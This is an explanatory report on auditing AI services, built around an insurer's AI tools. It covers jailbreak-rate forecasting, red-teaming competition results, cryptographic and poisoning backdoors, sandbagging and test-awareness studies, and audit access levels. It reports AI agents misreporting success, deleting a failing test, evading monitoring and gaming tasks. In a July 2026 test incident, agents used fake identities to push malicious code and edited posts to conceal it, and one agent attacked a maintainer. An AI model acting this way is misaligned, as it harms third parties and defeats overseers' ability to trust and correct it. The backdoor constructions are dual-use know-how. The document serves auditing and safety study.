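Real traffic is a better source for rates than red teaming, because a red team's hit rate does not measure how often a behaviour occurs in ordinary use. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), a study for the research group Transluce, covers 8,600 real sessions with AI coding agents. In around 2% of them, an agent seriously misrepresented its success, and in around 2% it evaded monitoring. One agent deleted a failing test and then said it had converted the tests. Rates may differ for other users, who may give their agents very different work.

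### Forecasting failures too rare to appear in a test

An auditor who has run a few hundred attacks would like to predict what will happen after a hundred thousand. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) presents a way to estimate this. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same input can fail once and succeed the next time. Recording each attempt only as a success or a failure leaves out how likely the input was to succeed. An invoice that fools the model on 3% of tries is much more worrying than one that fools it on 0.001%, even if both failed when the tester tried them once.

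The researchers call this percentage the elicitation probability, the chance p that a given input produces the unwanted behaviour on a single try. They measure it for every input in a small test, convert it to a score that rises with p, and look at how the highest scores are spread out:

$$\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$$

Let S(ψ) be the share of inputs that score above ψ. For many kinds of random quantity, extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and the like, predicts a nearly straight line at the top end:

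$$\ln S(\psi) = a\psi + b$$

Here a is negative, because fewer inputs reach higher scores. Jones and colleagues fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. Among n inputs, the most effective one should have roughly the score that only one input in n exceeds. Setting S(ψ) to 1/n and solving gives the forecast:

$$\psi_{\max}(n) = -\frac{\ln n + b}{a}$$

(The paper prints the last step with a minus sign before b, which doesn't follow from the line above it.) In terms of the probability p, each tenfold increase in n multiplies −ln p by the same factor, which is less than one.

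Suppose an auditor tries each of 1,000 forged invoices several hundred times. The most effective invoice fools the reader on 3.2% of tries. The tenth most effective, which marks the top 1 in 100, fools it on 1%. If p is the success rate, −ln p falls from 4.6 for the tenth invoice to 3.45 for the first, a factor of 0.75. For simplicity, the table extrapolates from these two points, but the real method would use all ten of the most effective invoices.

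| Number of forged invoices | Chance that the most effective one works on a single try |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1% (measured) |
| 1,000 | 3.2% (measured) |
| 10,000 | 7.5% (forecast) |
| 100,000 | 14% (forecast) |
| 1,000,000 | 23% (forecast) |

None of the tested invoices works reliably, but the forecast is that a million invoices would include one that works almost a quarter of the time.

The insurer may care more about the chance that any attempt succeeds. If each of n invoices gets one try, that chance is

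$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)$$

If each of 10,000 invoices has a 0.01% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 63%. Jones and colleagues also found in their data that the combined risk could be high even though no single request worked often.

To test the forecasts, the researchers had a model write 100,000 requests for information about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They gave the method between 100 and 1,000 requests and used it to predict how effective the most effective of 10,000 to 90,000 others would be. The models under test included Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku. The forecasts came within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when the researchers used 900 requests to forecast for 90,000. The average error was still a factor of about 50 (1.7 powers of ten), so the forecasts that missed must have been far off.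 A simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores was off by a factor of about 250. Low forecasts are the dangerous ones because they make a service look safer than it is, and the simpler method guessed too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method.

Most of these tests measured the chance that a model would produce one exact harmful sentence or keyword, which a computer can calculate without generating any answers. A smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku generated 100 to 500 answers for each request and counted any answer that contained a key ingredient. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted whether the most effective request would work more than half the time. In another experiment, the researchers gave a model up to 100,000 job descriptions and asked it multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown. The method's forecasts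 of the highest chance of a bad answer were off by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the bell curve. But the researchers warn that a model's multiple-choice answers may not match its behavior in more open-ended situations.

The forecasts can also help a red team decide whether to spend a fixed budget on many attacks from a cheap model or fewer from a better one. The method picked the right model 63% of the time, only slightly better than the 54% from always picking the model that was more often right. When the two models' results differed by more than a factor of 100, the method was right 79% of the time.

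The method works only if live inputs come from the same source as the test inputs. Jones and colleagues studied only changes in the number of requests, and they note that real adversaries may adjust to the model. A forecast based on last year's fraudulent invoices does not cover a garage that studies the reader and designs new ones. The fit also depends on just ten scores, so an unlucky test set can shift it a lot, and a small one may not reach far enough into the extremes for the line to be straight. If the reader fails only on one exact combination of words, the scores of all other invoices won't reveal it. The researchers checked the method only on deployments up to 1,000 times larger than the test. They expect it to work beyond that, but checking it on billions of requests would be too expensive.

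Optimised searches, which keep changing an input until it causes a failure, have different weaknesses. Jones and colleagues note that such a search can find failures too rare ever to occur in use, and can miss common ones if it tries the wrong inputs. An auditor with enough money should probably use a search to find faults and a forecast to judge how soon they will matter.

### What large red-teaming exercises have found

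The biggest public exercises come from Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI models and pays outsiders to break them. From March 8 to April 6, 2025, it ran a competition with AISI in which people tried to make AI agents break their rules. The competition covered 44 kinds of harmful behaviour and paid $171,800 in prizes. Gray Swan (2025) counted 1.8 million attempts on 22 models, of which 62,000 (3.4%) succeeded. In their paper on the competition, Zou, Lin and colleagues report that some successful attacks gave people data they had no right to see.

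A competition in November 2026 was larger. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of the company's safety tests, lists 5.7 million attempts to break 26 models, of which 157,308 (2.8%) succeeded. The success rate was lowest against GPT-6.1 Terra, at 0.3%, and highest against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, at 11.4%.

The models, targets and people all changed between the 3.4% and 2.8% results, so the difference doesn't show that models became slightly safer. The 2026 count also treats each message as an attempt, so when a long conversation ends in a break, every earlier message lowers the rate. Even against a model with a 0.3% rate, someone who made 1,000 attempts would have a 95% chance of at least one success if the attempts were independent.

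Attempts to break a model aren't independent, because skill varies enormously between testers. Of 4,508 participants, only 1,179 broke a model. The average participant sent about 1,260 messages, which would have produced about 35 breaks if every message had the same 2.8% chance of success. Some of the others may have hardly tried. Still, a red team of three participants picked at random would have had a 40% chance of including nobody who broke a model. An auditor who gets a clean report from three testers may therefore have hired nobody able to break the model, though professionals presumably do better than the average participant.

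The tracker, which Gray Swan launched on December 1, 2026, also measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks when there is no attacker. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that each model works through 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. This cheating, known as reward hacking, includes tampering with the scoring, crossing a boundary, or reaching the goal in a way that defeats its purpose. One agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it.

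| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The full comparison covers 20 models. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic models took the top seven places and that several open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, were among the worst.

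A gap between 0.8% and 62.8% on the same scenarios is far too large to be chance, and an insurer choosing a model for its payment agent should take it seriously. The gap between 0.8% and 1.1% is probably a handful of runs. But these figures are hit rates too, measured on scenarios that Gray Swan wrote to offer an agent some way to cheat, and nobody knows what share of an insurer's claims offer one. The figures also average over 25 scenarios, so an agent that cheated in a quarter of the runs of one scenario and never in the others would still average 1%. The insurer would need to test the payment agent on its own scenarios, such as a claim that the agent can close quickly only by skipping a required document.

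### The July 2026 incident

A red team has to give a service the chance to misbehave, and if the service can reach the outside world, its misbehaviour may affect real people and organisations. On July 28, 2026, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a system on which the institute was testing the hacking abilities of AI agents. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents had been acting against real people and organisations since July 25.

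AISI compared two simulated computer networks, each with a hidden piece of data for the agents to find. It did 122 runs in total, using seven models. It switched off the filters that normally block hacking so that it could measure the models' full ability, and left internet access on so that agents could download tools. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions outside the test. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

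In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It created fake identities to press the project's maintainer to accept the code, and when someone publicly challenged the change, it edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. AISI stopped the runs within an hour of the alert and found no resulting harm, but it acknowledged that in several cases the outcome had depended on an attentive person rather than a technical barrier.

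AISI had not told the agents to deceive anyone. It had not forbidden deception either, because it thought models with safety training did not need that instruction. In some runs, a mistake in the task description made the agent believe that no permitted solution existed. This may have pushed it towards forbidden ones, but agents also misbehaved in runs where the instructions were correct. AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and admits that it did not revisit the decision soon enough.

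Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) gives the count for Mythos 5 as nine of 43 runs. The runs were not independent, so this count should not be treated as a rate of 21%. One agent left public messages offering to cooperate with others on the same challenge, and later agents found the messages and reused that agent's accounts. Open internet access can therefore make a test's statistics unreliable, as well as making the test less safe.

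It was also unclear whether the model knew that its targets were real. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the situation for AISI in simulations. Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was attacking were part of the test, and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. It also often attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models gave similar results. The researchers recommend that evaluators treat such behaviour as important evidence of a fault even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. That seems right, since a payment agent that moves real money because it has wrongly decided the bank is imaginary has still moved the money. (How far models can recognise tests, and change their behaviour, is a larger question.)

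Other testers have had the same problem as AISI. *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (Axios, 2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.7 had broken into a real website that shared a name with the fictional company it was supposed to attack. Anthropic had told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. InternetUA reports that in July, OpenAI's agents escaped a controlled test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, while looking for the answers to a security evaluation.

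### How testing practice changed

AISI paused its highest-risk hacking tests and resumed most of its evaluations about two months later. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes three changes: tighter limits on internet access, monitoring of tests while they run, and a review of how AISI designs its evaluations and their environments. In its incident report, AISI had also promised extra checks that each task has a permitted solution. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that staff had scanned about 40,000 records of past tests for similar behaviour that no one had noticed.

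Better containment doesn't remove the fault in the model, and not all newer models are improving. In September, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out this kind of attack in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models. In its follow-up on the incident, AISI (2026) argues that a test environment has to prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

Australian government guidance from November 2026, *Securing AI testing environments*, applies the same principle to any organisation that tests AI agents for security work. It cautions against relying only on prompts or a model's own safeguards. It advises testers to make a threat model of how the agent could misuse its tools and network access, give the agent few permissions and short-lived credentials, and test the emergency shutdown beforehand.

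The document reader needs little of this, provided that it really can't open links or send emails, but the payment agent needs nearly all of it. Its testers should connect it to an imitation bank with invented customers and block every other outside connection before the first attack. This makes the test less realistic, because an imitation bank may accept payments that the real one would refuse, and a capable model may detect that the customers don't exist.

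## Services that behave differently when tested

Testing the payment agent with an imitation bank and invented customers is useful only if the agent behaves as it would with a real bank. Every test of a service depends on a similar assumption, which can be wrong for three reasons.

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present. If the fraud scorer's vendor has built it to return a score of zero whenever a photograph contains a certain pattern of pixels, the scorer can pass an audit of any size, because none of the test claims contain the pattern. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use. A payment agent that notices its bank has only twelve customers may be more careful than it would be with a real bank. Sandbagging is deliberately performing below one's ability in a test. It matters most when the auditor is checking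 for something the service shouldn't be able to do, because an agent that could get round the £5,000 rule will look safe if it fails on purpose when an auditor asks it to try.

People usually plant backdoors deliberately, while evaluation awareness tends to come with general ability and can arise without anyone intending it. Sandbagging can arise either way, since a dishonest developer can train a model to do it and a capable model may also infer that a low score is useful.

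### Backdoors that no test can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim et al., 2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a dishonest vendor can plant a backdoor that no efficient test will detect. In the paper's example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company delivers an accurate model, then sells applicants advice on how to change the last digits of the amount they request so that the bank always approves. The vendor of a fraud-scoring model could sell similar advice.

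The first construction uses a digital signature scheme, which has a secret key and a public key. Whoever holds the secret key can sign any message, and anyone with the public key can check the signature, but nobody without the secret key can produce a valid one in a feasible time. The vendor treats each claim as two parts: m, which is nearly all of it, and z, a few details that no one looks at, such as the faintest bits of a photograph. If the honest scorer h returns +1 for "suspicious" and −1 for "fine", the vendor delivers this instead:

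$$\tilde h(m,z)=\begin{cases}-h(m,z) & \text{if } z \text{ is a valid signature of } m\\ h(m,z) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The vendor gets a staged claim through by signing it and putting the signature in z. The two scorers agree on all other claims, so the delivered scorer is just as accurate. With a signature scheme of ordinary (128-bit) strength, an auditor who had submitted a billion random claims a second since the Big Bang would have had about one chance in a trillion of triggering the backdoor. Cleverer searches don't help, because finding a trigger amounts to forging a signature. Catching one fraudulent claim doesn't help much either, because its signature fits only that claim.

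An auditor who can see the scorer's weights is better off, because Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide the signature check. On close reading, the auditor might notice a component that a fraud scorer doesn't need, and that alone is a good reason to reject the scorer. But the auditor still couldn't produce a claim that triggers the check.

The second construction also defeats an auditor who sees all the weights and the training data. It applies to a simple kind of network with one hidden layer, whose weights the developer draws at random and never trains. Training sets only the output weights w:

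$$h(x)=\operatorname{sgn}\Big(\sum_i w_i\cos\big(2\pi(\langle g_i,x\rangle+b_i)\big)\Big)$$

Here x is the claim as a list of numbers, and the vectors g and offsets b are random. The dishonest vendor picks a secret vector k and draws each g so that its inner product with k is very close to a whole number plus a half. Adding k to any claim then shifts every cosine by half a cycle. Since cos(2π(t + ½)) = −cos(2πt), every term changes sign, and so does the answer. Anyone who knows k can confirm this quickly, but detecting it without k requires telling the vendor's vectors from ordinary random ones, a problem called Continuous Learning With Errors. Earlier work showed that this problem is at least as hard as certain long-studied problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions.

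The vendor follows the agreed training procedure on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. A client who checked every training step would find nothing wrong unless they also checked where those numbers came from. Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar construction for another simple network, which uses the common ReLU function instead of the cosine.

This second kind of backdoor has weaknesses, though. Anyone who has one altered claim and its original can find k by subtracting one from the other. Most networks in use are also trained further in every layer, and the paper doesn't establish whether the backdoor would survive that. The theorem therefore doesn't show that someone can hide a backdoor in a large language model from an auditor who has its weights. The signature backdoor, however, can survive further training, because the vendor can rewrite any network so that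 the usual training method doesn't change it.

The paper also considers defences that don't involve finding the backdoor. The client can supply the random numbers used in training and demand a proof that the vendor trained the model correctly, but this is expensive and doesn't suit a vendor who is being paid for its training method. The client can also add noise to each input and average the results, which removes the effect of small alterations, but a vendor who knows how much noise to expect can design the backdoor to work despite it.

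### The assumptions after autumn 2026

These theorems rely on three assumptions that certain problems are hard. None of these assumptions has been broken, but in autumn 2026 AI systems solved or made easier several other problems that experts had believed hard.

| Backdoor | Auditor it defeats | Assumption | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature check | One who can only query | One-way functions exist | Unproved, not refuted |
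| Random cosine network | One who sees the weights | Problems on arbitrary lattices are hard | Unproved, with some new support |
| Random ReLU network | One who sees the weights | Finding a planted clique is hard | Unproved, not refuted |

A one-way function is easy to compute and hard to reverse. The result that seems most threatening to it is OpenAI's refutation of the exponential time hypothesis in October. The hypothesis concerned 3-SAT, the problem of whether any assignment of true and false satisfies a certain kind of logical formula, and held that every algorithm needs time exponential in the number of variables, n. As Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the new algorithm takes roughly

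$$2^{O(n\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}$$

steps. This is less than exponential but still grows faster than any polynomial, and "hard" in the backdoor theorems means only that no polynomial-time algorithm exists. Fortnow adds that the algorithm gives nothing new for problems such as the travelling salesman, because translating them into 3-SAT adds too many variables. An auditor who tried to forge signatures by way of 3-SAT would probably run into the same difficulty.

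Proving that one-way functions exist would also prove that P ≠ NP. That question was still open on December 3, when Fortnow wrote in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) that he strongly believes P ≠ NP but doesn't expect to see a proof in his lifetime, whether by people or machines. A commenter replied that AI may soon do centuries of mathematical research in months. If someone found a fast algorithm showing that P = NP, auditors could use it to find signature backdoors, but it would also break most of the world's encryption.

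In October, *A 'Mathpocalypse' is freaking out cyber and finance experts* (Roberts, 2026) quoted a security expert at Johns Hopkins who warned that "We might lose public key cryptography." On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptographic schemes that protect the internet. They didn't name the schemes, but said that the US standards for resisting quantum computers are unaffected. A vendor who had built a backdoor on one of the weakened schemes might now be exposed. The theorem still holds, because anyone can build signatures from any one-way function, and a vendor can switch to a scheme that still works.

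The lattice assumption also came into question in November, when Anthropic posted a quantum algorithm for problems on module lattices, which have extra algebraic structure. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, explains that the algorithm does not break lattice-based cryptography. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of cryptographers, the attack would need far more computation than earlier ones when applied to the current standards. Anthropic found no better attack on unstructured lattices, and some of its other results strengthen the case for them. The cosine backdoor depends on arbitrary lattices, including unstructured ones, so the assumption behind it is slightly better supported than before.

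The planted clique problem is to find a group of k people who all know each other, hidden in a random network of n people. *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted Θ(√n)-cliques* (2026) notes that after decades of effort nobody has a polynomial-time algorithm when k is much smaller than √n. The October refutation doesn't help here, because trying all small groups already finds the clique in about n^(log n) steps, much faster than the new 3-SAT algorithm.

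### Backdoors and bad behaviour from training data

A vendor controls everything about a model's training, but an outsider may control only some of the data. If the insurer retrains its fraud scorer on past claims, a dishonest garage can send in hundreds of invoices with an unusual layout and hope that the scorer learns to associate the layout with honest claims. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) proves that backdoors planted only through the labels on training examples can't have the protection that a signature gives.

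If 500 labelled examples are enough to teach the scorer the garage's trigger, an auditor with 500 examples of the same kind can run the same training and get a model that recognises the trigger too. If the trigger is so complicated that nobody could learn it from examples, the scorer couldn't have learned it either. Experiments on four language models fitted this pattern. For a simple secret rule, the attack and the auditor's reconstruction became reliable together, and for a cryptographically hard one both stayed at chance. The argument doesn't apply to the 2022 constructions because their vendor tampers with the weights or the random numbers.

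The auditor still needs examples of the trigger. Once the insurer has caught the garage, it has many examples and can search its old claims for more. Before that it may have none, and access to the weights doesn't provide them. Kaneko's result is also about working out the rule behind a backdoor, not noticing that a backdoor exists.

Screening the training data for anything harmful may not let an auditor avoid the problem, because harmful data can be hard to recognise. In emergent misalignment, a model trained on narrow bad behaviour starts to behave badly in general. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues, 2026) extended an earlier experiment in which GPT-4o was trained on insecure code, which contained no malicious answers for a screener to find, and then gave malicious answers to unrelated questions.

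In October 2026, Balcells Obeso and colleagues at Anthropic showed in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* that data can pass a safety screen and still misalign a model. They told Claude to write such data for a small research model and let it practise against the screen, and it succeeded after enough attempts. The result doesn't mean that most screened data is dangerous, because few people who write ordinary data practise against the screen. But the value of a passed screen, like that of a clean red-team report, depends on how hard someone tried to get past.

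Screening cannot detect some traits. 80,000 Hours' *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*, an interview with an AI safety researcher, describes cases where one model picks up a trait from another model's outputs even though those outputs are unrelated to the trait. This happens mainly when both models come from the same base model, which is common because so many services depend on three model families.

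### Games that test the auditors

Researchers test whether auditors can catch hidden behaviour by building it into a model and asking other people to look for it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to exploit errors in the system that scored its answers, then gave it to four teams that didn't know this. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data discovered the objective, but the fourth, which could only query the model, did not. Anthropic has since released an open replication of the model for others to practise on.

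That game included no benign models, so it couldn't show how often the teams would have wrongly flagged one. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a study led by AISI, included some. A red team prepared five models. Two performed below their ability on some tests unless the input contained a secret password. The other three were benign, though two of those had harmless quirks. A blue team of three or four people then tried to work out which were which.

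At first, the blue team could read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes, which are simple detectors of signs of deception in a network's internal activity. In the second phase, it could also train the models on a few correct answers.

| | Without training access | With training access |
|---|---|---|
| Time allowed | 160 person-hours | 80 more person-hours |
| Sandbagging models caught | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
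| Benign models wrongly flagged | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Models classified correctly | 1 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

Tossing a coin for each model would judge 2.5 of the five correctly on average. After the first phase, the team was confident that only one model was fit to deploy, and that model was one of the two sandbaggers. An insurer relying on this judgment would have turned away all three honest vendors and hired a dishonest one.

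Training was still the most useful tool. When the researchers trained a sandbagging model on a single correct answer from the test, it returned to full performance every time. The blue team ran out of time to try this on the second sandbagger, but later analysis suggested that it would have worked. The same training improved some benign models too, so an improvement doesn't prove that a model was holding back. Taylor and colleagues recommend this training before measuring a model's abilities, whether or not anyone suspects sandbagging. The insurer's auditor could train a copy of the payment agent this way, then test whether it can get round the £5,000 rule.

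One blue team and ten models (including five from a practice game) are too few to give a general success rate. The researchers also trained the models directly to underperform, and sandbagging that comes from a model's own reasoning might be easier to spot or harder to undo. In later experiments summarised in *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of April 2026*, models resisted training by avoiding the behaviour it would have rewarded. They needed special fine-tuning to do so, and both monitoring and adding noise to their weights detected the resistance.

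The same summary describes a 2026 study of sabotage in code instead of models. Auditors examined 11 sabotaged codebases from AI safety research, and the best AI auditor achieved an AUROC of 0.77. This means that, given one sabotaged codebase and one honest one, it would rate the sabotaged one as more suspicious 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. People working with AI help did slightly worse. The best AI auditor did better than the blue team, but it would still be wrong in nearly a quarter of such comparisons, so it can't certify a codebase on its own.

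Open refusals are much easier to deal with than hidden underperformance. According to *GPT 6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, OpenAI counts a refusal as a success when it measures dangerous abilities, which gives a cautious upper limit on what the model can do. This doesn't work for a model that attempts the task and gets it wrong on purpose, because its answer looks like an ordinary mistake.

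### How often models recognise a test

Nolan reported in *‘I think you’re testing me’* (October 2025) that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognised when someone was testing it. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found evaluation awareness in 41.1% of samples from the newer GPT-6 Astra at high reasoning effort, according to the trade publication Forkast. OpenAI's November 2026 system card for GPT-6.2 Astra reported more signs of evaluation awareness, and in some tests the model was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

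Suppose the payment agent recognises a random 41.1% of tests and always behaves well in those. If it fails at a rate f in live use, the auditor will measure a rate of (1 − 0.411) × f, so the true rate is 1.7 times the measured one. After 3,000 tests without a failure, the upper limit on the true failure rate is then 0.17% instead of 0.1%, which an auditor could accept. But recognition is probably not random, because the tests that are easiest to recognise are probably those in which an auditor has planted a tempting opportunity. If the agent recognises every test of that kind, 3,000 clean results put no upper limit on how often it would misuse a real opportunity.

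Counts of this kind usually depend on the model mentioning the test in its written reasoning, so they miss cases where it recognizes the test but doesn't write that down. Forkast reports that researchers are worried because GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of earlier models, although monitors that look only at actions work better on it than on GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI's results show that a good score is hard to interpret when a model may have recognised the test. After its agents hacked Hugging Face in July, the company built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task will go beyond its authorised target. OpenAI reports in *GPT-6 Astra* that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra 0% of the time. A drop that large probably reflects some real improvement. But AISI found GPT-6 Astra more willing than earlier OpenAI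 models to attack software projects in simulations, and a model that is good at recognising tests may well recognise one based on a well-known incident. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a caution that observing no failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable across settings, and that readers should consider the results alongside the findings on evaluation awareness.

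Test awareness can also make a service look worse than it is, because a model may attack a target it believes is part of a test. Claude Mythos 5 often did this in AISI's replays of the July incident. An auditor therefore can't assume that test awareness always biases results in the same direction.

The best remedy is to remove any sign that the service is being tested. This is fairly easy for the document reader, because the insurer can slip test invoices into the live queue, where they look like all the others. It is much harder for the payment agent, which can inspect its environment for many steps before it does anything that matters.

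### Does a narrow job remove the incentive to deceive?

Drexler expected that narrow components would have no reason to deceive a tester. That is still reasonable for a small fraud scorer trained from scratch on a table of past claims, because it has no concept of an audit. But a vendor with a motive to deceive could plant a backdoor in a scorer that has none, and the 2022 theorems apply to this sort of simple classifier.

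The argument is weaker when the service is a general model with a narrow job, because training for a narrow task doesn't reliably produce narrow behaviour. A model trained on a narrow set of bad examples can learn to behave badly only in that area or to behave badly everywhere. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo, 2026) compared the two and found that the general version fitted the training data better and was more stable. The model could learn the narrow version when training included a penalty for changing its behaviour elsewhere. So in this case optimisation favoured the broad trait, which is close to the opposite of what Drexler expected.

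The broad trait can also interfere with testing. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Evans describes a model that Anthropic trained to cheat on coding tasks. When researchers gave it an ordinary coding job on a real safety research project, it would try to sabotage the work, even though its role was narrow and nobody had trained it to sabotage anything.

A milder example occurred without special training. Qureshi, in a summary of another interview with Evans, describes asking Claude for the probability that the AI investment bubble will burst. Claude gave lower probabilities when the user mentioned possibly investing in Anthropic, but not when the user mentioned Google or OpenAI, and it didn't disclose the difference. The bias appeared even though forecasting is a narrow task. A policy checker with a similar bias might interpret the wording more generously for some drivers than for others, and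 an auditor would notice only by submitting pairs of claims that are identical except for the driver.

Anthropic (2026) describes a coding agent that went well outside its job. After a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a library for drawing charts, rejected a change it had proposed, the agent published a personal attack on the maintainer to get the decision reversed. Anthropic also found harmful behaviour in simulations with models from several developers, but it was looking for such cases, so the results don't show how common the behaviour is.

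Some of the evidence is more favourable to Drexler. *Section 4b*, a summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, covers a test of whether models give better marks to work they believe Claude wrote. Claude Haiku 4.5 showed a measurable bias, but Mythos Preview's was under 0.2 points on a ten-point scale. Evans also thinks that good behaviour learned in narrow training may spread in the same way that bad behaviour does.

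On balance, Drexler's claim doesn't hold for general models in narrow roles. A prompt that tells a model to read invoices restricts what the model does far more than what it has learned. His advice to limit what a component can see and do holds up better. Whatever it learned in training, a document reader without internet access can't publish an attack on anyone, but it can still misreport an amount.

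### What looking inside the model adds

Interpretability, the study of how a network works internally, gives auditors evidence that doesn't depend on the model's answers. Wang and colleagues identified internal features, resembling personas, that control emergent misalignment. Soligo found that a single direction in a model's internal activity represents general misalignment, and developers could monitor or suppress that direction. Evans compares it to a knob that researchers can turn to make a model's behaviour more or less evil. An auditor could record such a signal while the payment agent handles test claims and again in live use, then investigate any difference.

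So far, these tools are more useful as grounds for further investigation than as proof. In the sandbagging game, the probes correctly indicated deception in one of the sandbagging models across many tests, but harmless quirks in other models also triggered them. The blue team didn't trust the probes enough to rely on them, though doing so would have somewhat improved its predictions. Faint problems are also hard to detect. In *Emergent misalignment evident in activations*, an AI agent searched for prompts that would reveal small amounts of bad training data in a model's internal activity. It raised the detection score from 8.75 to as much as 24.5, but the theoretical maximum was 95.

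If the lattice assumption holds, a dishonest vendor can plant the cosine backdoor in a model and no efficient method of inspecting the weights can find it, however good interpretability becomes. An insurer that distrusts the vendor of its fraud scorer would do better to train a simple scorer itself, using its own random numbers, than to pay for a closer inspection of the vendor's model.

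## Access, and whether the audited version is the one in use

An auditor can look inside a model only if its developer allows it. The insurer's auditor can send claims to the payment agent and read the results, but the model behind the agent runs on another company's computers. This limits what the auditor can conclude about the agent and makes it hard to tell whether the agent that pays claims next month is the same one that passed the audit.

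### What each kind of access allows

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) described the problem early, when outside auditors could do little more than query the leading models. The paper calls this black-box access. White-box access adds the model's weights, its internal activity and the ability to train it further. Grey-box access is anything in between, such as seeing the probability the model assigned to each word. Outside-the-box access means access to the developer's records, including training data, source code and internal test results.

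| What the auditor has | What it can establish about the payment agent | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | A failure rate on the kinds of input tried, and any fault the auditor triggers | Why the agent fails, and what other inputs would do |
| Logs and documentation | Whether the agent's reports match its actions, and whether internal tests happened as described | Anything that nobody recorded or that the company left out |
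| Weights and internal activity | Whether stronger attacks work, and whether a little training brings out abilities the agent didn't show | Whether customers get these weights |
| Training and company records | Whether test claims were in the training data, and where a bad habit came from | Whether the records are complete |

An auditor who has the weights can mount stronger attacks, because they can calculate how to change an input to make a chosen output more likely instead of guessing. An auditor who can only send queries also can't see which part of the system produced a response. If the payment agent refuses a suspicious claim, the auditor can't tell whether the model refused or a separate filter blocked its answer. The difference matters because someone may later switch the filter off.

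Later experiments mostly support Casper and colleagues. In the 2025 auditing game with a hidden objective, the only team that failed was the one limited to querying the model. But the blue team in the sandbagging game could examine the internal activity of its five models and still misjudged four of them, so deeper access doesn't guarantee a better audit.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an informative audit needs at least black-box access, since only queries give concrete evidence about the particular system. It also claims that the results are guaranteed to match how the system behaves in practice. This claim is too strong, because the model may behave differently when it detects a test, or the provider may give customers a different version.

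### The four AI Assurance Levels

The current scheme is the set of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposed in January. At higher levels, the auditor takes less on trust.

| Level | Access | What the auditor still can't detect | Rough cost | Readiness, as judged in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, a few weeks to a few months | Queries to several model versions, some private documents | Gaps between documents and practice, any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 | Achievable now |
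| AAL-2, months | Some internal access, logs, staff interviews, part of the training data | Undisclosed training runs, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, several years | All models, training data and safety decisions | Very elaborate deception, compromised hardware | Several million dollars a year | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
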